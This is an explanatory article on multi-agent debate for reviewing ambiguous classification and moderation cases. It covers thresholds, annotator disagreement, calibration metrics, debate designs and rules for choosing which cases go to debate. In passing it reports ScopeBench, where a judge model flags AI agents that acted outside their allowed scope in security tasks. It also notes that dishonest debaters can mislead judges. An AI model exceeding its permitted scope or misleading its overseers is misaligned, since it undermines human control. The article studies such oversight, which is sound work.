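# Multi-agent debate for ambiguous classification cases: calibration and error detection

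## What is an ambiguous case, and how is a decision on it scored?

In multi-agent debate, several language models, or several copies of one model, exchange arguments about a question before a system chooses an answer. Some classification systems use it to review difficult items. A classifier first gives every item (such as a post, a chat message, or a record of what an AI agent did) a provisional label. The uncertain items then go to a small group of models. A challenger looks for reasons against the provisional label, and in some designs a defender argues for it or for the harmless reading. A judge, which can be a model or a person, reads the exchange and gives the verdict. This arrangement is called selective debate because most items never reach the debate stage. The usual comparison is the single-judge baseline, in which one model decides the same item without debate. Whether debate justifies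 the extra computation depends on the kind of items debated and how evaluators scored the verdicts.

### Score, threshold and boundary

In a hypothetical case, a chat service for the general public has a rule against individual health advice, and its assistant writes to a user, "most adults with that headache take ibuprofen and wait". A classifier scores the message 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher score means stronger signs of a violation. The operator treats every message scoring 0.5 or above as a violation, so the service blocks this one. That threshold is the decision boundary, the score at which the label changes. With "some adults" in place of "most adults", the message might have scored 0.48 and reached the user.

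*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) treats the cutoff as a matter of policy, and nothing in the message itself determines it. If the score is a reliable probability, arithmetic can help set the cutoff. Let *a* be the harm from a false alarm and *b* the harm from a missed violation. Blocking a message with score *s* does less expected harm than allowing it when *s* × *b* exceeds (1 − *s*) × *a*, or equivalently when *s* exceeds *a*/(*a* + *b*). An operator who considers a miss four times as bad as a false alarm should therefore block messages scoring above 0.2, so the ibuprofen message, still at 0.52, is no longer close to the cutoff.

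An ambiguous case is one on which informed people disagree because context is missing, the rule is unclear or their values differ. Ambiguity often coincides with closeness to a classifier's decision boundary, but not always, because closeness depends on the classifier and its threshold. For example, a classifier that saw little Tagalog in training may score a plain Tagalog insult at 0.5 although every speaker of the language would remove it.

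### Why informed people disagree

The words "that headache" refer to an earlier message. If the user had asked how people usually get over a hangover, the reply is general information. If she had written that her head had hurt for four days after a fall, it is bad advice to one person. A reviewer who sees only the reply cannot tell which it is. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) points out that annotators seldom get much context, although information about an author's probable race or language variety changes their judgements of hate speech.

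Even when the reviewer has the whole conversation, the wording of the rule does not settle the case. The rule forbids *individual* advice and the sentence is about most adults, but a user with a headache will read it as being about her. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes ambiguity that enters when someone drafts a rule from ambiguity that enters when someone applies it, since even a well-drafted rule can be read inconsistently in new circumstances. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compared two vision-language models, gemma4 and qwen3.5, under the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. Where the models' decisions differed, they cited quite different parts of the policy. Two authors then reviewed the disagreements independently. On items that fell between "rude" and "safe",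 they agreed on which model had decided better in only 40% of cases.

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) measures how unclear a policy is by asking a group of raters whether it permits each of a set of cases. If *x̄* is the average probability of a "yes" on a case, the disagreement score for that case is 4*x̄*(1 − *x̄*). It is 0 when all raters firmly agree, 0.84 when they split seven to three, and 1 when they split evenly. The policy's ambiguity is the average score over all cases. Each score is the exact sum of two parts, one from raters' own uncertainty and one from differences between raters. The ibuprofen message would score 1 if ten reviewers each gave "yes" a 50% probability, and also if five firmly blocked it and five firmly passed it. The validation is preliminary because scores from simulated raters were shown to correlate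 with scores from people in only one policy domain.

Two reviewers who have read the same conversation and agree on the rule's purpose may still disagree because their values differ. One may give more weight to the rare user with a brain bleed, and the other to the many users who would get harmless, useful common knowledge. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) look for this pattern among model agents, where two agents give similar justifications but reach opposite conclusions. They call it a candidate signature of value conflict and do not claim that it reveals the cause of a disagreement. Values can also differ within a group. In its discussion of reclaimed slurs, *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) argues that comparing insiders with outsiders misses the range of views within one community. An operator can write a rule that takes a side, which will make reviewers more consistent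 but will not make people outside the review team agree that the answer is right.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) calls a disagreement reducible if it shrinks as raters get more context, expertise or time, and irreducible if it stays constant. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) tested the remedies separately on human raters of toxic comments. Added context lowered individual raters' uncertainty by 25.7% in the tenth of comments where it was highest. Guidelines from deliberation lowered disagreement between raters by 11.2% in the tenth where that was highest. But giving context for every comment, needed or not, raised disagreement between raters by 3.54%. A debate between models can at best help with what is in the text they are given, so it cannot recover a missing message.

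Annotators sometimes disagree because one of them made a mistake, not because the case is ambiguous. In *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026), two annotators differed on 48 of 186 pairs of a post and a fact-checking note, and 13 of the 48 differences (27.1%) came from reading or attention errors, such as overlooking a clause. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019), whose team coded long research papers, found that most of its disagreements arose because one annotator had caught a passage that others had missed. A raw count of split votes therefore overstates the number of ambiguous cases. A challenger in a debate might correct such mistakes by quoting the overlooked text.

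Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, examined 4.3 million moderation actions in 24 Reddit communities and found that about one in seven was disputed, meaning that at least two moderators had taken contrary actions on the same item. The communities lean towards political and controversial topics. Almost half of the disputed actions came from cases involving a bot moderator, so the figure includes corrections of a word filter as well as differences of judgement.

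A hard-to-detect violation differs from an ambiguous case because it has a right answer, even though the signs are subtle. Suppose the assistant writes, "with your weight and those kidneys I'd stay in the second column of the leaflet". The message names no drug or dose, so a classifier might score it at 0.04, but a careful reader who has the conversation can see that it gives one person advice on dosage. That score is on the wrong side of the boundary and far from it, so a system that sends only scores between 0.4 and 0.6 to debate will never send this case.

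### What a "correct" label means

An evaluator scores a verdict by comparing it with a label, and most studies use the majority label. This label is easy to obtain and gives a single answer, but it is the same whether the vote was six to four or ten to zero. The voting form can also hide information. Guerdan and colleagues observe that a reviewer who finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable must still tick one box, so the tally reflects how reviewers choose between reasonable answers as well as their opinions.

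Other studies take the correct label from an expert or from whoever decided last. Alipour and colleagues treat the final moderation action as the truth because it persisted. When one human moderator reversed another, the one who made the reversal had on average 51 days' more experience. That is some reason to trust the label when the question depends on knowledge of local rules, but when it depends on values, seniority is a sign of authority and little evidence of being right.

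The remaining option is to keep the distribution of labels. If four reviewers in ten would block the ibuprofen message, the correct answer is 40%, and a good classifier should return something close to that. The operator still has to decide whether to block the message, which requires a second cutoff. With a cutoff of 50% the message is harmless, and with a cutoff of 30% it is a violation, so the "correct" label depends on the cutoff.

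*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, September 2026) shows clearly how this affects a judge's scores. The benchmark gives AI agents web-security tasks with a written scope that lists what they may not touch. A single judge, Claude Sonnet 5 with tools for searching the record, decides without debate whether the agent went out of scope. Five annotators labelled 100 records action by action, and the majority set the reference label, giving 74 records with violations and 26 in scope.

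A positive, here and throughout, is a case in which a violation or error is present. Recall is the share of positives that the judge flags, and the judge flagged all 74, which makes 100%. Precision is the share of flags that are right: 74 of 83, or 89.2%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the judge flags: 9 of 26, or 34.6%. (Caldwell and colleagues report its complement, specificity, at 65.4%.)

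Most of the judge's false positives fell on records that the annotators disagreed about. The judge flagged nine of the 26 records that a majority of the five expert annotators cleared, or about a third. Eight of those nine were among the 15 records that one or two annotators had also flagged, and one was among the 11 that all five cleared. Across all 68 records with unanimous labels, the judge matched the annotators on 67. Scoring against the majority label counts the eight disputed decisions as full errors, while scoring against the distribution of labels reflects that 20% or 40% of the annotators agreed with the judge.

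These figures somewhat overstate the judge's performance, because the team had access to the 100 records while developing it. Caldwell and colleagues therefore had one expert label another 100 records without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge had flagged half of them, and all came from runs in which an automatic check had found nothing. The expert found no violations among the 50 unflagged records but confirmed only 36 of the 50 flagged ones. In the benchmark's main count, the automatic check proved 227 violations and the judge flagged another 331. If the judge's precision is the same there as in the audit, about 240 of those 331 are real.

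Precision also depends on how common violations are. Three quarters of the 100 labelled records were violations. If only one record in a hundred were a violation, the judge would raise roughly 35 flags for each correct one, assuming the same recall and false-positive rate. Precision measured on a test set rich in violations is therefore a very poor guide to precision in a live service.

### Scoring the confidence

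Recall and precision depend only on whether each verdict is right or wrong. A system that must decide which verdicts to trust, or which to hand to a human reviewer (escalation), also needs a usable confidence for each verdict. A single judge's confidence is the probability it gives to its own verdict, so a violation score of 0.1 means a confidence of 0.9 in "harmless".

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of verdicts that are right. If a judge gives ten verdicts, each at confidence 0.9, and seven are right, the gap is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. When confidence varies, verdicts are grouped by similar confidence, and the expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute gap between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size. The ten verdicts here form one group, so their ECE is 0.2. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between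 confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The seven right verdicts contribute (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 each and the three wrong ones contribute (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 each, so the score is (0.07 + 2.43)/10 = 0.25. Lower is better for both measures.

Discrimination is how well a score ranks right verdicts above wrong ones, or violations above harmless cases. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn right verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. AUARC, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, is the average accuracy of the verdicts that remain as the least confident are removed one by one. The same ten verdicts, seven right and three wrong, can score very differently on these measures depending on the confidence assigned to each.

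| Confidence given | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | AUARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on all ten | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 on all ten | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 on the seven right, 0.5 on the three wrong | 0.22 | 0.08 | 1.0 | 0.94 |

The judge in the middle row is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify its mistakes. The judge in the bottom row has the worst ECE in the table, yet having a person review its three least confident verdicts would catch every error. A study that reports only one of these measures therefore doesn't show whether the confidence is suitable for its intended use. Actual differences are smaller than in these examples. Wawer and Chudziak tested how well two signals predict which of 1,000 posts human annotators would split on. They report an AUROC of 0.61 for the stated confidence of one GPT-5.4-Nano agent and 0.72 for their measure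 of how five such agents disagree.

Ambiguous cases usually come in small samples, so scores on them are noisy. A judge whose true accuracy is 90% will still get seven or fewer right in about 7% of batches of ten cases.

Calibration is harder to measure when the reference label is a majority vote. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) used a data set in which 100 people had judged whether one sentence follows from another. They imagined a perfect predictor that returns the exact share of votes for each answer. Its top answer always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence is only the majority's share of the vote. Because it reports the disagreement faithfully, its ECE is 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, an ordinary language model of the time. Baan and colleagues propose instead measuring the distance between the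 predicted and human distributions for each item. If people split 70 to 30 and a model returns 90 to 10, the distance is 0.2. This method needs many votes per item, which few moderation data sets have.

### Two origins of debate

The use of argument between models to settle hard questions comes from two rather different proposals. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to supervise systems whose answers might contain flaws too subtle for a person to notice. Two agents each state an answer to a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each agent gains by exposing the other's errors. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in such a game, and Irving and colleagues say that whether this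 holds in any given setting is an empirical question. They support the claim with an analogy from complexity theory, in which optimal play lets a judge limited to quick (polynomial-time) checks decide any problem in PSPACE, a class thought to be far larger than what the judge could settle alone. In their only experiment, which involved no language, two agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a weak classifier, whose accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels. They proposed debate mainly as a training method, after which an agent could answer without an opponent.

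Early tests with human judges gave mixed results. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that earlier debates of one or two turns on reading-comprehension questions did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes a later success with longer debates, in which the judge could not read the story but could question the debaters. It also notes a known weakness of the central claim, which is that a dishonest debater can build an argument so long and tangled that the honest debater has no short reply.

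In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), several copies of a model answer a question independently. Each copy then reads the others' answers and revises its own, usually for two rounds, until they converge. No agent is assigned to oppose the others, and there is no judge. With three copies of the ChatGPT of early 2023, debate reached 81.8% accuracy on arithmetic problems, against 67.0% for one copy and 69.0% for a majority vote among copies. On school mathematics the lead over the vote was narrower, 85.0% to 81.0%, and debate took more computation than a single answer. In some cases every copy began wrong and the group still reached the right answer. The models also tended to agree with one another, which can just as easily produce wrong consensus, the agreement of all agents on an incorrect label.

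Researchers now use the word "debate" for both designs. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 141 studies and found no widely accepted definition. Some definitions require a common final answer, and some require a judge. The survey's own criteria exclude one-way feedback, so they would exclude a challenger that files a single objection and gets no reply, although this is an easy and obvious way to review a provisional label.

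## How do a challenger and a judge review a case?

The ibuprofen message had a score of 0.52 and a provisional label of "violation". Suppose the user had written earlier that her head had hurt for four days after a fall, and had then asked what people usually do about it.

### One review, step by step

The system first sends the challenger the rule, the conversation, the message and the provisional label, and asks for the best reasons why the label is wrong. Because the label is "violation", the challenger has to argue that the message is harmless. If the score had been 0.48, it would have had to argue that the message is a violation. It might write: "The rule forbids individual advice. This sentence reports what most adults do, and it gives no dose and no instruction."

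The defender gets the same material and the challenger's argument. It might reply, "The only headache discussed in this conversation is the user's, and it started after a fall, so telling her that people wait is advising her to wait."

In a second round, both agents see everything written so far. The challenger points out that the user asked what people usually do and that the assistant answered her question. The defender replies that the answer is still about the same person's headache, despite its general wording. The judge then reads the rule, the conversation and the four arguments. It returns the label "violation" with a confidence of 0.8, so the message stays blocked. The reason it gives is that "that headache" ties a general statement to one person's injury.

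A single judge reading the same conversation could also have noticed the fall. The debate made it more likely that someone would look for it, and it brought the detail to the judge's attention.

Agents usually see only part of what the others produce. In the debater instructions printed in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025), each agent writes private reasoning and then an argument, and the judge sees only the argument. Motger and colleagues surveyed 151 debate designs and found that 86.1% pass arguments on word for word, while 10.6% pass on a summary. A summary is shorter, but it may leave out the detail that decides the case.

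The order of speaking also matters. In a sequential debate, the second speaker reads the first speaker's argument before replying. In a simultaneous debate, both write at once and see only the earlier rounds. In the survey, the two formats were about equally common (42.4% sequential, 47.0% simultaneous). *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) compared them on 145 moral and opinion questions. The debaters were o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku. The sequential format significantly favoured the second speaker, whose last argument nobody can answer. In the ibuprofen review, the defender speaks second, so this advantage favours the provisional label.

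### A published system: MAD-ACC

Baba and Chudziak (2026), in *Multi-Agent Dialectical Refinement for Enhanced Argument Classification*, apply this procedure to student essays. (CourtGuard and BARRED apply debate to policy violations.) Their system, MAD-ACC, classifies a marked statement as a *major claim* (the essay's thesis), a *claim* (a point that other statements support) or a *premise* (a reason, example or piece of evidence). Claims and premises are easy to confuse because they differ in their role in the essay, which the wording may not show.

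An agent called the manager first estimates a probability for each label. The system randomly assigns the two most probable labels to a proponent and an opponent, so the role names don't reveal which label the manager rated more probable. Each debater defends its label in two rounds, for four turns in all. In preliminary trials, Baba and Chudziak found that one round often failed to bring out the disagreement and that longer debates became repetitive. The judge then reads the essay, the transcript and the label definitions, and chooses a label. The manager and the debaters run on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge runs on the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

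One essay comparing university dormitories with apartments includes the statement "an apartment is more expensive". It sounds like a fact offered as evidence, and the manager labelled it a premise. The opponent, assigned to defend the label "claim", pointed out that the rest of the paragraph responds to the statement, at one point with the words "this is only partially true". The judge accepted that it is a claim.

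The test set has 80 essays, containing 1,266 statements, from a public corpus of 402. Baba and Chudziak score each method by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the three labels.

| Method | Macro F1 | F1 on claims |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, direct answer | 78.5 | 57.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, step-by-step reasoning | 79.2 | 58.5 |
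| Gemini 2.5 Pro, single judge with the same definitions | 84.9 | 72.5 |
| MAD-ACC | 85.7 | 74.5 |
| Fine-tuned model from earlier work | 89.5 | not given |

The most relevant baseline is the single judge on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the same model and instructions as MAD-ACC's judge but no debate. Moving from Flash to Pro with full definitions raised macro F1 by 5.7 points, and the debate added 0.8. On 1,266 statements, that is perhaps a dozen more correct labels, and Baba and Chudziak report no significance test. The comparison is also unequal because MAD-ACC makes six model calls per statement and the single judge makes one. No baseline used six calls without debate, for example to take a majority vote. MAD-ACC debated every statement, clear or not, so the result does not test selective debate.

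### Choices in the design

In the survey by Motger and colleagues, which covers papers found up to July 2025, 38.4% of the designs have a judge. Another 21.9% have a summarizer, which condenses the exchange, and 17.2% have a leader, which decides who speaks. Verifiers, which check statements for correctness, appear in 6.0%, and editors, which write the final answer, in 3.3%. One design can have several of these roles. Motger and colleagues don't count challengers, because they treat opposition as a "stance" that a designer can give to any debater. At most 38.4% of the designs can therefore have both a challenger and a judge, and the true share may be much lower.

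A designer can give each agent a fixed side or let it choose one. Fixed sides guarantee that at least one agent looks for contrary evidence, even when all of them would have favoured the same label. *RedDebate* (2025) takes this furthest, with a "devil" agent that must reject another agent's answers whether or not they are correct, and must keep objecting when they improve. The debaters in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* also have fixed sides, but they must find the opponent's strongest correct point and either adopt it or limit its scope.

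Models that are free to choose a side do not always choose the one they believe. Carro and colleagues identified the answer each model gave consistently, described to it a judge likely to hold the opposite view, and let it pick a side. The models tended to pick the judge's side. But they were more persuasive when they argued for their own view, although another model, GPT-5-chat, rated their arguments against it as better written. A judge may therefore respond to something other than the quality of the argument, and if sides are assigned, a label could have an advantage because its debater already believes it. Running the debate a second time with the sides exchanged would balance this advantage but double the computation. Another option is a critic that is free to agree with the provisional label.

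A challenger can also work without a defender, in which case the provisional label takes the place of a defence. This saves at least one call per round, but only the judge can then answer a bad objection. The judge can do part of a defender's work by asking questions, as in the "consultancy" format that Carro and colleagues used for comparison, where one model argues for an answer and the judge questions it.

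In 81.5% of the surveyed designs, all agents in a debate run on the same model. The argument for mixing models is that they make different mistakes, so one may catch what another misses. But a weaker model can persuade a stronger one to abandon a correct answer. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges that discuss their verdicts. The best mixed group (Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-1.7B) reached 84.52% accuracy, while Qwen3-4B alone reached 87.81%. The other two models in that group were weaker, so the result is weak evidence about mixing models of equal strength. Even when a mixed group does well, the gain may come from its best member rather than from the mixing.

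Whether the judge should read the original text depends on the purpose of the debate. Irving and colleagues proposed debate to help a judge who could not check the material unaided. A moderation system has the message and can show it to the judge, who can then check every quotation. Some systems still withhold the source, as BLUEmed does when searching for medical errors, so the judge depends entirely on what the debaters choose to quote.

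### A judge, a vote or a jury

In 52.3% of the surveyed designs, the debaters decide the verdict together, and in 39.1% a judge decides. Among the 97 designs with a stated decision rule, 46.4% use a majority vote and 20.6% continue until all agents agree. A few hybrid designs use a judge only when the agents tie or fail to agree.

A challenger and a defender are bound to opposite labels, so a vote between them makes no sense. Voting works only if agents may change their minds, and they seldom do. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) ran debates on 50 opinion questions with GPT-5.6, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. With friendly instructions, agents reported strong agreement with the previous speaker in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies, depending on the group. With hostile instructions, they did so in 9.5% to 19.3%. Yet in every group, agents ended with the option they had started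 with in more than 92% of comparisons, so a vote after such a debate will mostly repeat the vote before it. The questions had no correct answers, so the study cannot show whether the agents were right to hold their positions.

*Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2026) combines advocates and a judge with a jury, a group of judges who vote. Together they pick the better of two answers to a question, and a verdict counts as correct if it matches human preference. Each advocate defends one answer and sees the opposing answer, the opponent's last argument and the judge's latest feedback. The judge scores both sides from 1 to 20 on six criteria, such as accuracy and depth. Five jurors then read the whole record without knowing which advocate wrote what, and the majority decides. All jurors run on the same model, but each has a persona, such as a social worker or a retired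 professor of ethics.

In the one-round version of D3, three advocates per answer write in parallel and the system merges their arguments. In the longer version, one advocate per answer argues for up to five rounds, and the debate stops early if the scores settle or the budget runs out. Of 1,200 such debates, 58% stopped by the second round, and forcing them to continue changed only 6% of verdicts.

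On MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, a single GPT-4-Turbo judge reached 72.5% accuracy and used about 850 tokens per case. With GPT-4-Turbo in every role, the one-round version reached 85.1% with 3,050 tokens, and the longer version reached 86.3% with 4,650. The one-round version improved accuracy less with the open model Llama-3-70B, from 68.3% to 73.9%.

These gains seem to come mainly from the jury. When Harrasse and colleagues tested variants of the one-round version, a single juror without a persona scored 72.5%, the same as the single-judge baseline. Five jurors without personas scored 81.3%, and five with personas scored 85.1%. If the single juror read the debate, the arguments added nothing to its score; otherwise, the test didn't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the votes. Testing five jurors without any debate would have settled the question, but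 the results include no such baseline.

One of D3's judge instructions also asks for feedback that leads to "more divergent scores in future rounds". This helps when one answer is better, but in an ambiguous case, where informed reviewers would split evenly, it would push the debate towards a clear winner that the case does not support.

### What assigned opposition can do to a verdict

A challenger may help because a model tends not to look for evidence against its own answer. Baba and Chudziak built MAD-ACC partly because a model that reviews its own work often reinforces its first mistake. An agent told to defend the label "claim" has to search the essay for signs that the statement is a claim, and it may well find them if they exist.

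The challenger will write an objection whether or not it finds a problem. Suppose the assistant had told the same user to take two more ibuprofen that night, and the classifier had scored the message 0.97. A challenger could still argue that the assistant was only repeating the leaflet. If the challenger objects in every case, the judge learns nothing from the fact that it objected and has to rely entirely on how good the objection is, so a fluent but weak objection can overturn a correct label.

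A later experiment by the same team shows signs of this. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (Baba and Chudziak, 2026) used nearly the same system to decide whether one statement supports another, attacks it or has no relation to it. When all 2,407 pairs went to debate, 249 labels changed for the better and 236 for the worse. Macro F1 was 0.561, compared with 0.578 for a single Gemini 2.5 Pro judge. Where the manager's confidence margin was above 0.8, the debate changed 49 labels, 62% of them for the worse. Baba and Chudziak attribute this to one debater building a plausible counterargument that misled the judge. That is likely, but 49 changes is a small sample, and when the first labels are nearly always right, almost any change will be a mistake.

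The judge in that experiment already had some protection from its instructions, which were to penalise links without support in the text and to answer "no relation" when neither side had given enough evidence. A moderation system could set a similar burden of proof by keeping the provisional label unless the challenger quotes a specific passage from the conversation.

Agents without assigned sides can also abandon correct answers. In *SLMJury*, when three copies of Qwen3-4B disagreed at the start, a correct copy gave way to its mistaken peers in 35–40% of cases. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) tried telling agents that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers. This did not significantly reduce the number of correct answers that agents abandoned after reading the other agents' responses, and in many cases the number rose.

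## How are the uncertain cases chosen?

A system that sends only some items to debate needs a rule for choosing them. The rule uses information available before the debate, such as a score, a stated confidence or the answers of other models. Debate cannot correct errors in items the rule does not select, however good the challenger is.

### What selection can gain

In an invented example, a classifier labels 100,000 items and gets 6,000 wrong. The rule selects 8,000 items for debate, of which 3,600 are mislabelled. Debate corrects 40% of those errors (1,440) but makes 10% of the 4,400 correct labels wrong (440), so 5,000 errors remain. The other 2,400 original errors were on items the classifier had labelled confidently, and even a perfect debate would not have corrected them because no agent reviewed those items.

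Debating all 100,000 items at the same rates would leave 13,000 errors instead of 5,000, because it would correct 2,400 errors and create 9,400 new ones. Suppose debate corrects a share *c* of wrong labels and spoils a share *s* of right ones. On a group of items with error rate *e*, it does more good than harm only if *e* × *c* exceeds (1 − *e*) × *s*, which means *e* must exceed *s*/(*s* + *c*). With the rates above, that threshold is 20%. The selected items have an error rate of 45%, and the rest have 2.6%. In practice *c* and *s* will differ between groups, and confident errors are probably harder to correct, but the calculation shows why the choice of items matters so much. A rule that selected 8,000 items containing 4,800 of the errors would leave 4,400 errors after debate, with no change to the debate itself.

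The 2,400 missed errors do not appear in the debate records. To estimate their number, an operator can have people check a random sample of the items that the rule did not select. In the example, a sample of 1,000 such items would contain about 26 errors.

### Scores and stated confidence

The signal that takes the least compute is the distance between the classifier's score and its threshold. Selecting items whose scores fall in a band around the threshold catches the ibuprofen message but misses the one about the user's kidneys. The band also has to move with the threshold. If the operator lowers the threshold to 0.2, a band around 0.5 selects items that are no longer close to changing label.

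When the classifier is a language model, the system can identify uncertain cases from the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) of its answer. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, use these probabilities in a system called LASE. One model, the leader, first answers alone. If any token in its final answer has a probability below a cutoff, or if the model spread its probability too widely over alternatives, LASE calls in peers one at a time, beginning with an adversarial check, until the leader's answer no longer looks uncertain.

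Answers tend to be right more often when their lowest token probability is high. Yoa and colleagues pooled 2,000 answers by Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini to the MATH-500 set of mathematics problems. When the lowest token probability was at least 0.99, 85.5% of the answers were right, compared with 50.9% when it was below 0.50. About one in seven of the most confident answers was still wrong, and a rule that accepts that group without further checks would miss those errors.

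On the same problems, LASE with Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 87.2% accuracy, compared with 80.0% for a single answer, 86.4% for a majority vote of seven and 74.8% for debate on every problem. Its lead over the vote is only four problems out of 500. The saving in tokens is clearer, with LASE using about 1,100 per problem, the vote 5,200 and full debate 11,800. Yoa and colleagues also prove that selective debate must raise accuracy, but the proof assumes that a debate in which no peer has the right answer does no harm on average. This is a strong assumption, because debate can make nearly as many correct labels wrong as it corrects, as it did in Baba and Chudziak's study of argument relations.

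A system can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026), in *iMAD*, tried several prompts for this and found that wrong answers often received high confidence, sometimes higher than right ones. Answers with hesitant or shallow reasoning could also receive high confidence. DOWN, an earlier method, holds a debate when confidence falls below a cutoff. With the cutoff at 0.8, it scored 88.1% on OKVQA, a set of questions about pictures, compared with 88.3% for a single agent without debate. DOWN's designers intended users to tune the cutoff on labelled data from each task, which Fan and colleagues did not do, so the comparison is somewhat harsh on DOWN.

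Baba and Chudziak got a better result in that study by using stated confidence to choose which cases to debate. The manager agent proposes the first label and gives it a probability. If the probability is above 0.70, the system accepts the label. Otherwise, it sends the pair of statements to debate. The table also includes weighted F1, an average that gives more weight to common labels.

| Method | Pairs debated (of 2,407) | Macro F1 | Weighted F1 |
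|---|---|---|---|
| Manager alone | 0 | 0.562 | 0.656 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, step-by-step reasoning | 0 | 0.560 | 0.684 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, single judge | 0 | 0.578 | 0.666 |
| Debate at confidence 0.70 or below | 332 | 0.585 | 0.672 |
| Debate at confidence 0.75 or below | 1,160 | 0.571 | 0.680 |
| Debate on every pair | 2,407 | 0.561 | 0.664 |

With the cutoff at 0.70, selective debate had the highest macro F1 of all the methods that needed no training, while debate on every pair scored below the single Pro judge. The 332 selective debates improved 84 labels and worsened 48. Subtracting these from the totals for full debate shows that the other 2,075 debates improved 165 labels and worsened 188. The break-even calculation predicts this pattern.

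The evidence is weaker than the ranking suggests. The lead over the single Pro judge is 0.007, with no significance test, and Baba and Chudziak chose the cutoff after seeing the test results. Only 42 pairs are labelled "attack", yet that class counts for a third of the macro F1. By weighted F1, plain step-by-step reasoning beat every form of debate. The debate's judge also ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model than the manager's. A fair baseline would have sent the same 332 pairs to a single Pro judge. Without it, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the arguments and how much from using a better model on the hard pairs.

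The number of debates was also sensitive to small changes in the cutoff. Raising the cutoff from 0.70 to 0.75 added 828 debates, and raising it again to 0.80 added only 24. The manager apparently gave the same few round numbers repeatedly, so its stated confidence could not be used to rank those 828 pairs. An operator who could run only, say, 600 debates would have had to choose among them at random.

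### Agreement among samples and between models

A system can ask the same model several times, with some randomness in its output, and select the items on which its answers differ. This catches errors when the model's answers vary, but misses those it repeats every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied these repeated errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They call an error self-consistent if the model gives the same wrong answer by default and in all 15 random samples. They tested nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Repeated sampling therefore misses a larger share of the errors that larger models make.

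Semantic entropy, which measures how widely the samples spread over different meanings, separated right answers from inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. For self-consistent errors it scored 0.36 to 0.54, about chance or worse. This is partly by definition, because Tan and colleagues selected these errors by the agreement of their samples. The poor result from a different signal is more telling. When the model judged whether its own answer was true, the AUROC was 0.53 to 0.75 on self-consistent errors and 0.67 to 0.85 on inconsistent ones. In a medical case study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) also found that models with higher self-consistency were more vulnerable to clinician-confirmed mistakes, even after controlling for benchmark scores.

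A second model may help because it may not make the same self-consistent errors as the first. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore trained a small detector on the internal activations of a second model as it processed the first model's answer. For one model, Mistral-12B, adding this detector raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors in science questions from 0.77 to 0.85. The method requires access to activations, which commercial services seldom provide.

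*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), however, compared the answers of up to 349 models on multiple-choice tests and found that when two models were both wrong, they often chose the same wrong option. This was more common between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models. The finding is compatible with the 9.6%, which comes from one pair of models and from questions with no list of options, where a model can be wrong in many different ways. In moderation, by contrast, when the only labels are "violation" and "harmless", two judges that are both wrong always agree.

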